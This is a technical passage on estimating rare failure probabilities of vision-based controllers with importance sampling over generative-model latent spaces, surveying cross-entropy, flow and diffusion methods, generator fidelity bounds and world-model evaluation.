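Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) show how severe this can be in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*. They fitted mixtures of eight Gaussians to failures in problems with 40 to 202 dimensions, all with failure probabilities between 0.0006 and 0.001. With cross-entropy, their estimates of the failure probability were on average at least 99.7 percent too low in every problem, which would make a system look hundreds of times safer than it is.

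Cross-entropy with full Gaussians does worse in high dimensions partly because there are more quantities to fit. A Gaussian's covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries in 100 dimensions and about 500,000 in 1,000 dimensions. Uribe and colleagues tested the method on the half-space problem in up to 1,000 dimensions and found that it got steadily worse as the dimension increased, although the failure probability stayed the same.

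### Keeping most of the noise unchanged

The half-space example suggests addressing this by making the proposal differ from the prior only in directions that affect failure. The density factors for the unchanged directions then cancel in the weight.

Uribe and colleagues use gradients to look for those directions. They take a smooth version of the failure condition, compute the gradient of its logarithm at many sampled latent codes, and average the outer product of each gradient with itself. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the directions that matter. The method fits a Gaussian only in those directions and samples the others from the prior. On the half-space problem, it found a single direction and worked equally well in 2 and 1,000 dimensions. On a curved problem with two important directions, it estimated a failure probability of 6.61 × 10⁻⁶, against a true value of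 6.62 × 10⁻⁶.

They also cite a rule of thumb that this takes between 2 and 10 times r ln d gradients, where r is the number of important directions and d is the number of dimensions. For one important direction in a noise array of 921,600 numbers, that would be between 27 and 137 gradients. Even one gradient is hard to get in a controller test, because it has to pass through the generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion over many frames.

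Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer avoid gradients by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, each with only eight learned directions and equal noise in all the others. This was a large improvement over full Gaussians. On four of their five problems, the average cross-entropy estimate was within 2.4 percent of the true value after 30,000 samples. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples has a relative error of about 19 percent.

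The fifth problem, which has 202 dimensions, was an F-16 autopilot with drifting roll and pitch sensors. After about 69,000 samples, the estimates were 49 percent too low on average and varied widely between trials. Plain Monte Carlo would have been off by about 15 percent. However, the low-rank proposals produced both stalls and ground collisions, while the full Gaussians produced only stalls.

Many of the benchmarks are easy for these methods. Two of the four successes come from a test function whose failures depend on only two directions, whatever the nominal dimension. It is not known whether failures in an image generator's latent space have such a simple structure. A low-rank proposal would work well if failures came from glare controlled by one latent number, but it could leave out few directions if many separate numbers could each cause a failure, as in the earlier example with 200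 failure regions.

Long runs are another difficulty. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its frames, so a small mismatch in each frame compounds over the run. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* lets the proposal depend on the current state instead of using one distribution for the whole run. For a taxiing aircraft, such a proposal could change the latent code very little in mid-taxiway and make large changes only near the edge. On four sequential systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than plain Monte Carlo and the other importance-sampling methods tested.

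### Failure regions that the proposal misses

The effective sample size can be high even when the samples miss an entire failure region. Suppose the controller fails when z₁ is above 3 or below −3, so P_f is 0.0027, and the tester uses the proposal centred at 3. A sample falls below −3 about once in a billion runs. After 340 runs, the tester will almost certainly report a value near 0.00135, half the true one, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

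If such a sample appeared, its weight would be at least 730,000, and the estimate would be far too high. The true variance with this proposal is much greater than with plain Monte Carlo, which would need only about 37,000 runs for a 10 percent error and would sample both regions.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, give a two-dimensional example with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. With three mixture components, the improved cross-entropy method missed that region. Its estimates varied by only 7 percent over 50 repetitions, but their average was 24 percent off. Doubling the number of components increased this error. Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because every run can miss the same region.

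They describe each code by its length and its direction from the origin and fit a separate distribution to each. This suits a Gaussian latent space, where most codes lie in a thin shell around the origin. In the early rounds they use a heavy-tailed distribution of lengths, which reaches distant failures sooner. They start with 20 components and delete redundant ones. The estimates varied more, by 15 percent, but their average was only 8 percent off.

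A simpler safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the prior. If that share is 10 percent, the proposal's density is never less than a tenth of the prior's, so no weight can exceed 10. In the two-sided example, 10,000 runs would include 1,000 from the prior, and one or two of those would probably land in the missed region. That is too few for an accurate estimate, but the tester could use them to see where to add a component.

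A tester can also start from failures found by earlier searches, such as adaptive stress testing, by placing one mixture component at each distinct failure and then adjusting the components with the cross-entropy method. The search doesn't need to have found the most likely failure in each region, because these failures are only starting points for the fit.

### Flow mixtures and surrogates

Gaussian components fit badly when the failure region is curved. A proposal can have a more complicated shape, but the tester must be able to compute its density to calculate the importance weights. Normalizing flows are popular because they meet both needs. Computing a flow's density requires the determinant of a Jacobian, but this Jacobian belongs to the proposal, and designers choose layers that make the determinant easy to compute.

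*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) starts with several Gaussians and passes them through one shared flow, which bends them towards the failure regions. A repulsion term in the training objective discourages the components from settling on the same region. During training, between 5 and 50 percent of the samples come from a broad distribution. The method needs no gradients of the simulator and no known failures to start from.

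The estimate's error depends heavily on the number of components. In a two-dimensional problem with four separate failure regions, the relative error was 49 percent with two components and 2 percent with four, using 100 samples per training round in both cases.

On a problem with 100 dimensions and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the estimates varied by 6 percent. Each used 72,000 simulations, including 700 training rounds and a final sample. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 800 million to match that precision. At 300 dimensions, the variation rose to 13 percent. Failure again depends on only a few directions, in this case four.

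An older flow-based method did much worse on another of their problems, which has 51 dimensions. Its estimates averaged 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, while the true value is 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. Helal and Elvira present the method as stable but wrong, since they list a variation of 3.3 percent. But they also report an average logarithmic error of 6 for the same runs, and estimates that varied by only 3.3 percent around 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ would have an error of about 1.5. The variation was more likely 3.3 times the mean, which would make this an ordinary case of weight collapse.

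Their final estimate uses the learned mixture alone, without the broad distribution. This keeps the weights even, but without that safeguard the estimate will omit any region that training missed. The heavy-tailed part of Gao and Karniadakis's proposal also fades out by the last round. A cautious tester could keep a small share of prior samples to the end and accept a slightly larger error.

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, a surrogate model can reduce the number needed. Renganathan and Booth aim to use hundreds instead of thousands. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin and its own uncertainty, and use its estimated chance of failure at each input to build the proposal distribution. Every new simulation improves both the surrogate and the estimate of P_f. They also mix in the original input distribution so that sampling eventually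 reaches every region, and they reuse old samples by dividing by the mixture density of all the proposals so far. Smoothing samples into a density becomes inaccurate in high dimensions, so this approach probably suits a VAE with a few latent variables better than a diffusion model.

### Sampling in the latent space of a flow

The methods so far took the space of random inputs as given. Kruse and colleagues ask whether the latent space of a trained generator is a better place to sample than the space of its outputs. They trained normalizing flows on the outcomes of three simulated systems:

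- A wheeled robot drives for 40 seconds and may reverse its turning direction after 15. Its outcome has 3 numbers, for position and heading.
- A racing car drifts around a corner without spinning out of control. Its outcome has 8 numbers.
- An F-16 recovers from a dive with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. Its outcome has 12 numbers.

For each system, they mapped the points representing each kind of failure into latent space, drew the smallest ellipsoid that contains them, and counted every code inside it as a failure. Each system had two kinds of failure and therefore two ellipsoids. This quick geometric test replaces the simulator, so a "sample" in this experiment isn't a new simulation.

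The table gives their results for cross-entropy in latent space. Coverage means the same as in the DiFS experiments. The values in the plain Monte Carlo column come from applying the formula at the start of this section to the same number of samples.

| System | True failure probability | Samples | Average error | Plain Monte Carlo error | Coverage in latent space | Coverage in original space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
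| Robot | 0.0072 | 4,560 | +48% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Racing car | 0.0062 | 29,900 | −4% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| F-16 | 0.0043 | 300,000 | −61.5% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The latent space was easier to explore. Samples drawn there covered the failures better on all three systems, and cross-entropy needed fewer of them to converge. On the F-16, the two methods that ran in the original space found almost no failures and estimated a failure probability near zero. For the racing car, the average cross-entropy estimate in the original space was only 1 percent off, but individual estimates varied by 66 percent, compared with 1 percent in latent space.

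The results are much less impressive as probability estimates, and only the racing car's was more accurate than plain Monte Carlo. More sampling wouldn't have helped with the F-16, because its estimates differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between trials. Sequential sampling in latent space was off by almost the same amount, so the error must come from something the two methods share.

One possible explanation for the robot's overestimate is the ellipsoid. In three dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around a cube has 2.7 times the cube's volume, so an ellipsoid fitted around failures can include many outcomes that aren't failures. Kruse and colleagues chose this shape partly because it is conservative. However, sequential sampling in the original space also used ellipsoids, and its estimate was only 6 percent too high. The flow bends the failure region when mapping it into latent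 space, so an ellipsoid around the region there may enclose a different set of outcomes.

The F-16 estimate is too low, which an oversized ellipsoid can't explain. Kruse and colleagues built the ellipsoids from a small subset of the training data, which may have left out some failures. The flow may also give failures too little probability. Training maximizes the average log-likelihood of the data, and failures make up only 0.43 percent of the data. A flow that underestimated their total probability by 61.5 percent but was otherwise perfect would lose only about 0.0015 nats of average log-likelihood.

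To separate these causes, the tester could draw codes from the prior, map them to outcomes, and apply the original failure criterion instead of the ellipsoid. If the share of failures is still too low, the flow is the cause.

Including the training simulations also changes the comparison. The F-16 flow was trained on a million simulations, and counting the failures among them would have given P_f with an error of about 1.5 percent. Counting failures in the other training runs would have given errors of about 4 percent for the robot and 2 percent for the racing car. Kruse and colleagues point out that a trained flow can be reused when the failure criteria change, but so can a stored list of simulation outcomes. The flow has a real advantage only when failures are so rare that the list contains almost none, which is also when its fit is least certain.

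### From state vectors to images

These outcomes were short lists of numbers, not images. No published experiment seems to have used importance sampling over the latent codes of a GAN, an autoencoder or a diffusion model to estimate the failure probability of a camera-based controller. The closest work uses diffusion models to estimate the probability of extreme weather. These models output maps, which resemble images in size and structure.

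Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, used a model that generates monthly maps of temperature, humidity, rain and wind. Their sampler adds fresh noise at each of 200 denoising steps, so the random input consists of the initial noise and all the later noise. At every step, they push each map in the population a little towards the rare event. If the push shifts the noise by a vector δ and ε is the random noise drawn at that step, the shift changes the log weight by

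−‖δ‖²/2 − δ · ε

This is the half-space weight again, with δ in place of the shift of 3. It contains neither the density of the map nor a Jacobian determinant. A second term accounts for the target changing from step to step. The method resamples whenever the effective sample size falls below a set share of the population. The estimate is unbiased for the sampler they use, even when the pushes are badly chosen, though bad pushes increase its variance. The random moves after resampling are only approximate in practice and can introduce a small bias.

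They estimated the probability of a July that is both very hot and very dry in the Pacific Northwest, using 1,024 maps per estimate. They compared the results with reference values from about 10 million ordinary samples. For events with probabilities of 3.1 × 10⁻³, 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the average estimates were within 4 percent of the reference values, and single estimates varied by 7 to 11 percent. After allowing for the extra computation per map, the method was 9, 47 and 1,413 times as fast as plain Monte Carlo, respectively.

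Importance sampling doesn't always outperform ordinary sampling on such models. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) steers a weather model towards tropical cyclones and weights each sample using its probabilities with and without steering. Importance sampling compared better with ordinary sampling as events became more extreme, but the paper suggests only that it could outperform ordinary sampling for events rarer than those tested. The paper also found that steering towards one quantity (the chance of a cyclone) and measuring another (wind speed) adds uncertainty.

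That last point suggests a difficulty for controller tests. An average temperature is a simple, smooth function of a map, and can be estimated fairly well from a half-denoised map. But whether an aircraft leaves the taxiway depends on how a neural network responds to a whole sequence of images. A tester would need a smooth substitute for failure, such as the smallest distance to the taxiway edge, and its value might not predict the outcome well until the images are nearly finished.

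One way around the problem is to leave out the images. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) samples the perception system's outputs from a model of its errors. For the taxiing controller, that would mean drawing two numbers per frame, the estimated crosstrack position and heading error. This space is much smaller, and the weights are easier to control. But the method draws each output afresh given the current state, so it handles persistent glare no better than latent codes redrawn at every frame. Engineers also can't use it to find out which images cause the failures.

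The runway VAE with 8 latent numbers would be a good first test of the full method. If the tester keeps one code for a whole run, the problem has 8 dimensions plus the starting state, which is small enough for ordinary cross-entropy. The images and the controller are also small, so millions of plain Monte Carlo runs are probably feasible as a reference. The tester could first count any deviation of more than 5 metres as a failure, compare the cross-entropy and Monte Carlo estimates, and then move to the real limit of 10 metres. Even an exact answer would be the failure probability under this generator and prior, which may differ from the probability on a real runway.

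## What a failure probability computed in a generator says about the real system

More simulated runs reduce the sampling error of a failure probability, but they don't correct errors in the generator. Even an exact calculation gives only the chance of failure when the images come from this generator and the latent codes from its prior. The chance of failure with the real camera is a different number, and it can be many times higher.

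### How far apart the two probabilities can be

The total variation distance gives a limit on this gap. For real runs with distribution P and generated runs with distribution Q, it is the largest difference in the probability of any single event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. "The controller fails" is one of the events, so

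|P(failure) − Q(failure)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose the estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the distance is 0.01. The real failure probability could then be anywhere from zero to 1.01 percent, which is 101 times the estimate. The distance must be no more than 0.0001 to guarantee that the real probability is at most double the estimate.

P and Q must describe whole runs, because each action affects later images. Suppose the starting states and the vehicle's dynamics are correct, and that at every frame, whatever has happened so far, the generator's distribution for the next image is within ε of the camera's. The distance between P and Q for a run of T frames is then at most Tε. For this bound to be 0.0001 over 100 frames, ε must be one in a million.

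The bound is often useless when applied to the images themselves. A real camera with any sensor noise almost never produces an image exactly on the thin surface formed by the taxiing generator's images. The total variation distance between real and generated images is then 1, so the bound allows any failure probability, even if the controller responds to both kinds of image in the same way.

The bound makes more sense when applied to the controller's outputs, because the aircraft's path depends on an image only through the position and heading the network estimates from it. The distance between the distributions of these estimates is never larger than the distance between the image distributions, and can be far smaller. Geng and colleagues set a similar goal for their image model, which has to lead the controller to the right action but doesn't have to match the camera pixel by pixel.

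### Why a distance of 0.0001 is so hard to confirm

A tester can get a lower bound on the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions by training a classifier to tell their samples apart. If its accuracy is *a* on new samples, half of them real, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 60 percent shows a distance of at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50 percent doesn't show that the distance is zero, because a better classifier might still find a difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) proposes a method of this kind for auditing synthetic data, but the method is aimed at Gaussian and related distributions, which camera images don't follow.

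At a distance of 0.0001, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.005 percent of the time, and telling that apart from guessing would take more than 100 million images. Katz and colleagues had 10,000, and a random set of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of a kind of view that appears in one frame in 10,000.

Real runs are a more direct test. After about 30,000 of them without a failure, a tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the real failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. At 40 seconds for each 200-metre run, that would take two weeks of nonstop taxiing, and the generator's estimate would no longer be needed. With only a few hundred real runs, a tester can detect large errors in the estimate but has to look for smaller ones by examining how the generator was built.

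### Conditions missing from the training data

The most serious error comes from conditions that the generator can't produce. For example, Seo and colleagues couldn't steer a driving model to a collision because its training data contained none. The videos they steered toward a collision matched the description of one less well than random videos from a version of the model fine-tuned on collision data.

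The collision probability estimated with the version that lacked collision data would be close to zero for almost any controller, and the problem would not be visible in the importance weights.

If a share m of real runs takes place in conditions missing from the generator, the real failure probability is

P(failure) = (1 − m) × p_covered + m × p_missing

Suppose the controller fails in 1 of 10,000 runs under the conditions the generator covers. If 1 percent of real runs take place in rain, which the training data lacked, and the controller fails in a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is about 11 in 10,000. The taxiing generator could easily have gaps of this kind, because its training images come from one stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

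A generator can also fail to produce conditions that are in its training data. Katz and colleagues needed a smaller version of their generator for verification and trained it in two ways. The version trained to copy the larger generator's images worked well. The version trained against the discriminator seemed to produce only views of the gaps between centreline dashes. This fault, called mode collapse, is common in GANs. A failure probability computed with the second version would apply to a runway with hardly any centreline.

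### Conditions in the wrong proportions

A generator may cover every condition and still produce some of them too often. Suppose fog appears in 5 percent of the training images but in only 0.5 percent of real runs, and the controller fails in 1 percent of foggy runs and 0.01 percent of clear ones. The failure probability is about 6 in 10,000 with the training proportions but only 1.5 in 10,000 with the real ones.

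This error is easy to correct if the generator takes the condition as an input. The tester estimates the failure probability separately for each condition and weights the results by how often each condition occurs in service. If the latent code instead determines a condition such as the weather, the tester first has to find out which codes produce fog.

Adding failures to the training data makes the proportions harder to get right. The collision data let Seo and colleagues' model generate crashes, but a model trained on such data will probably produce crashes more often than they happen in real traffic. This does little harm when a tester is searching for possible failures, but to estimate a probability, the tester would need to know how often the added events happen on real roads.

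### Extreme values

Gaussian codes also limit how often a generator can produce extreme outputs. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any ordinary neural network g with Gaussian codes, and any direction u in the space of outputs,

Pr(|u · (g(z) − E[g(z)])| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²)

Here u has length 1 and E[g(z)] is the average output. K depends on the number of outputs and on how steeply the network can change them. Under this bound, the probability of an output far from the average falls very fast with distance, which statisticians call a light tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the distance might only halve the probability. Larger networks and more data can increase K but can't change the form of the bound. Tam and Dunson prove the same kind of limit for diffusion models and a slightly weaker one for uniform codes.

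One test used 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. In each coordinate, half of the values lie within 1 of the centre, but about 64 of the 10,000 lie more than 100 away. A GAN with 64 Gaussian latent variables matched the centre well but produced no outliers. Other GANs and a diffusion model did the same. A GAN trained on 16 years of daily stock-market returns also produced too few large gains and losses.

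The theorem matters less for generators of camera images than for generators of wind gusts, vehicle paths or sensor errors. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so its tails are already light, and a steep enough generator can make a bright frame as common as necessary. For images, a bigger concern is that training barely penalises errors in how often rare views appear, as with the F-16 flow.

### How long a condition lasts

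A generator can reproduce single frames perfectly and still give the wrong failure probability for a run. Suppose one code in 1,000 produces an image that makes the controller fail immediately, and a run has 100 frames. If the tester redraws the code at every frame, the failure probability is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

If the tester draws one code and keeps it for the whole run, the failure probability is 0.1 percent. The images are equally common in both tests. If the real condition lasts about ten frames, as a patch of glare might, a run contains about ten independent conditions and the probability is about 1 percent.

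Redrawing the code can also be the less cautious choice. Suppose instead that the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after ten bad frames in a row. With one code per run, the failure probability is still 0.1 percent. With a new code at every frame, it is about 1 in 10²⁸, so the tester would conclude that the controller practically never fails.

Whether conditions stay fixed or change during a run matters less in formal verification. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains an image generator on simulated runs with fixed conditions, but lets the conditions change independently at every step during verification. This is safe because the verifier checks every possible sequence, including those in which nothing changes. A failure probability, however, depends on how common each sequence is, so the tester needs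 to measure how long conditions last. One way is to recover the latent codes of consecutive frames from real recordings and see how quickly they change.

### Checks on the generated images

Katz and colleagues turn their nearest-image distances into a measure of coverage called recall. For a training image oᵢ taken in state sᵢ, the distance is

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − g(sᵢ, z)‖

Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall is the share of training images with a distance below a chosen limit. A verification tool solves the minimisation, so the result doesn't depend on whether a search happens to find the minimum. The measure clearly identified the network that had lost the dashes.

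Recall doesn't measure how often the generator produces each image. An image produced by one code in a million counts as much as an image produced by one in ten. When Katz and colleagues cut the latent range, they discarded 36 percent of the codes, but recall hardly changed. Their measure also uses the training images, so it can't reveal conditions missing from them.

Ma and colleagues explicitly assume coverage, meaning that for every state and every real environment, some latent code gives an image within ε of the real one. Under this assumption, if the controller is safe for all generated images and everything within ε of them, it is also safe with the real camera. The argument covers the worst case, so it doesn't depend on the frequency of any code. The only probability in it concerns the starting state.

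The assumption has to hold for every real image, which no sample can confirm. Ma and colleagues justify it by the amount of training data and the richness of the generator. For their tests with a small physical car, they fine-tuned the generator on 400 real images. Even if 400 new images were all within the limit, up to about 0.75 percent of real images could still be outside it.

Their guarantee for starting states is also too coarse for very rare failures. With N random starting states, of which a share v passes verification, the probability of safety is at least

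v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with confidence 1 − δ. They used 2,000 states. If all of them passed, the guarantee at 95 percent confidence would be 97 percent safety. Reaching 99.99 percent with this formula would take about 184 million states.

Newer image models are more accurate than the GANs. On the taxiing images, Akinwande and colleagues raised structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, from 0.849 to 0.904 with a network of the same size. On colour images for an emergency-braking test, the score rose from 0.489 to 0.823. However, they trained and tested on simulated frames, and they point out that there is no formal guarantee that their model matches a real camera.

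A more accurate image doesn't always give more accurate control. Geng and colleagues compared three models on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill:

| Image model | Image error | Average action error (scale −1 to 1) | Difference in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| Without latent code, trained to match images | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| Without latent code, trained to match images and actions | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |

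Removing the latent code cut the image error by a factor of about 20 but barely reduced the error in the car's path. Training on the controller's actions as well almost eliminated the path error, although the image error rose slightly. When Geng and colleagues gave the actions too much weight, the images became much worse while the path stayed accurate, because the image model was fitting this controller instead of the camera. A tester who retrains the controller therefore has to check the image model again.

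These path differences are averages over 20 starting states, so they would probably miss an error that affects one run in 10,000.

### Comparing success rates

Robotics researchers test video generators, which they call world models, by running the same controller in the generator and in a reference system. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that agreement on the outcomes matters more than whether the video looks right. Comparing outcomes is the right kind of test for a failure probability, but the errors are still far too large to estimate how often rare failures happen.

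*PrimeSim* (2026) reports one of the closest matches. Its researchers ran eight robot controllers from the same 300 starting states in a conventional simulator and in their world model. The success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. An error of 2.8 points is 280 times as large as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Another world model in the same test predicted a success rate of about 67 percent for a controller that actually succeeded 85 percent of the time, so its predicted failure rate was more than double the actual one.

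Other world models make controllers look too good. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing models often showed a failed grasp as a success, and that better training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *ProWorld* (2026), a line fitted to the results predicts an 18 percent success rate for a controller that never succeeds. Adding recordings of failures to the training data lowered this to 10.5 percent. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its models made tasks too easy, though it used only five real runs per task and controller. Since the errors go in both directions, a tester can't apply a standard correction.

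The correlation between predicted and real success rates can be high despite such errors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, but if a world model halved every failure rate, the correlation would be 1. World models are therefore more useful for ranking controllers than for certifying one, and *PrimeSim* ranked all eight of its controllers in the right order.

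A model can also agree with a reference system on success rates but get the causes of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how often each type of failure occurred in seven world models and in a reference system. The models' frequencies differed from the reference by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. One model's success rates correlated with the reference at 0.60, but its rates of failure in carrying out a movement correlated at only 0.35.

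### Priors on physical quantities

Some of these problems disappear if the random inputs are quantities that engineers can measure. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They varied the glide slope (the angle of descent) and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator rendered an image for each combination, and they counted a failure when the network missed the runway.

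The glide slope had a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance ranged up to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A Gaussian process, updated after each result, was used to select new combinations that explored uncertain areas, refined the boundary between success and failure, or were likely to fail. Of the 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, whereas random sampling would have found about 6. Weighting the results by the two distributions gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58 percent per image.

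Moss and colleagues stress that this figure depends heavily on the chosen distributions. If the network failed whenever the glide slope was above 4.5 degrees, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6 degrees would increase the failure probability from 0.135 to 0.62 percent, almost five times as high.

The advantage is that the standard deviation can be measured. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the distributions from historical flight data. A thousand recorded approaches would give the standard deviation to within about 2 percent, and an error of that size changes the failure probability in this example by about a quarter. But only one or two of those approaches would be steeper than 4.5 degrees, so the shape of the tail would still be an assumption. Flight records don't include values for a GAN's latent code, so there is no comparable data for fitting its prior.

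When new flight data change the distribution p, the tester can reuse the old simulation results by updating p in each importance weight p/q, as long as the old proposal q covers the new distribution. This would also work for a generator like Akinwande and colleagues', in which each latent number stands for a physical condition such as lighting.

Two physical quantities can't describe every difference between images, and the simulator's pictures may be wrong. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of safe combinations and comparing the detector's outputs. A camera-based test could combine both approaches by using measured distributions for position, weather and time of day, and a latent code only for what remains, such as skid marks.

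### Reporting the probability

A careful report gives the failure probability together with the choices and evidence behind it:

- the exact failure condition, the length of a run and the distribution of starting states
- the generator, the latent prior, any truncation, and how often the code changes during a run, with a second estimate for another plausible choice
- the sampling error, separately from any error in the generator
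- where and when the training images were taken, which operating conditions they lack, and how common those conditions are in service
- the difference between the controller's outputs on real and generated images, measured on recordings that played no part in training
- the number of real runs and how many of them failed

When real failures are too rare to count, the tester can compare the generator's predicted rate for a milder event with the real rate. If the aircraft drifts more than 2 metres from the centreline in about 5 percent of real runs, 400 runs give that rate with a relative error of about 22 percent. That is precise enough to rule out a generator that predicts 15 percent. A prediction of 5 percent would be useful evidence for the generator, although it may still be wrong about drifts of 10 metres.

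Real runs without a failure are useful too. 400 comparable runs without a failure would rule out the 9.5 percent failure probability estimated with a new latent code at every frame, but they couldn't distinguish a probability of 0.1 percent from 0.5 percent or 0.01 percent.
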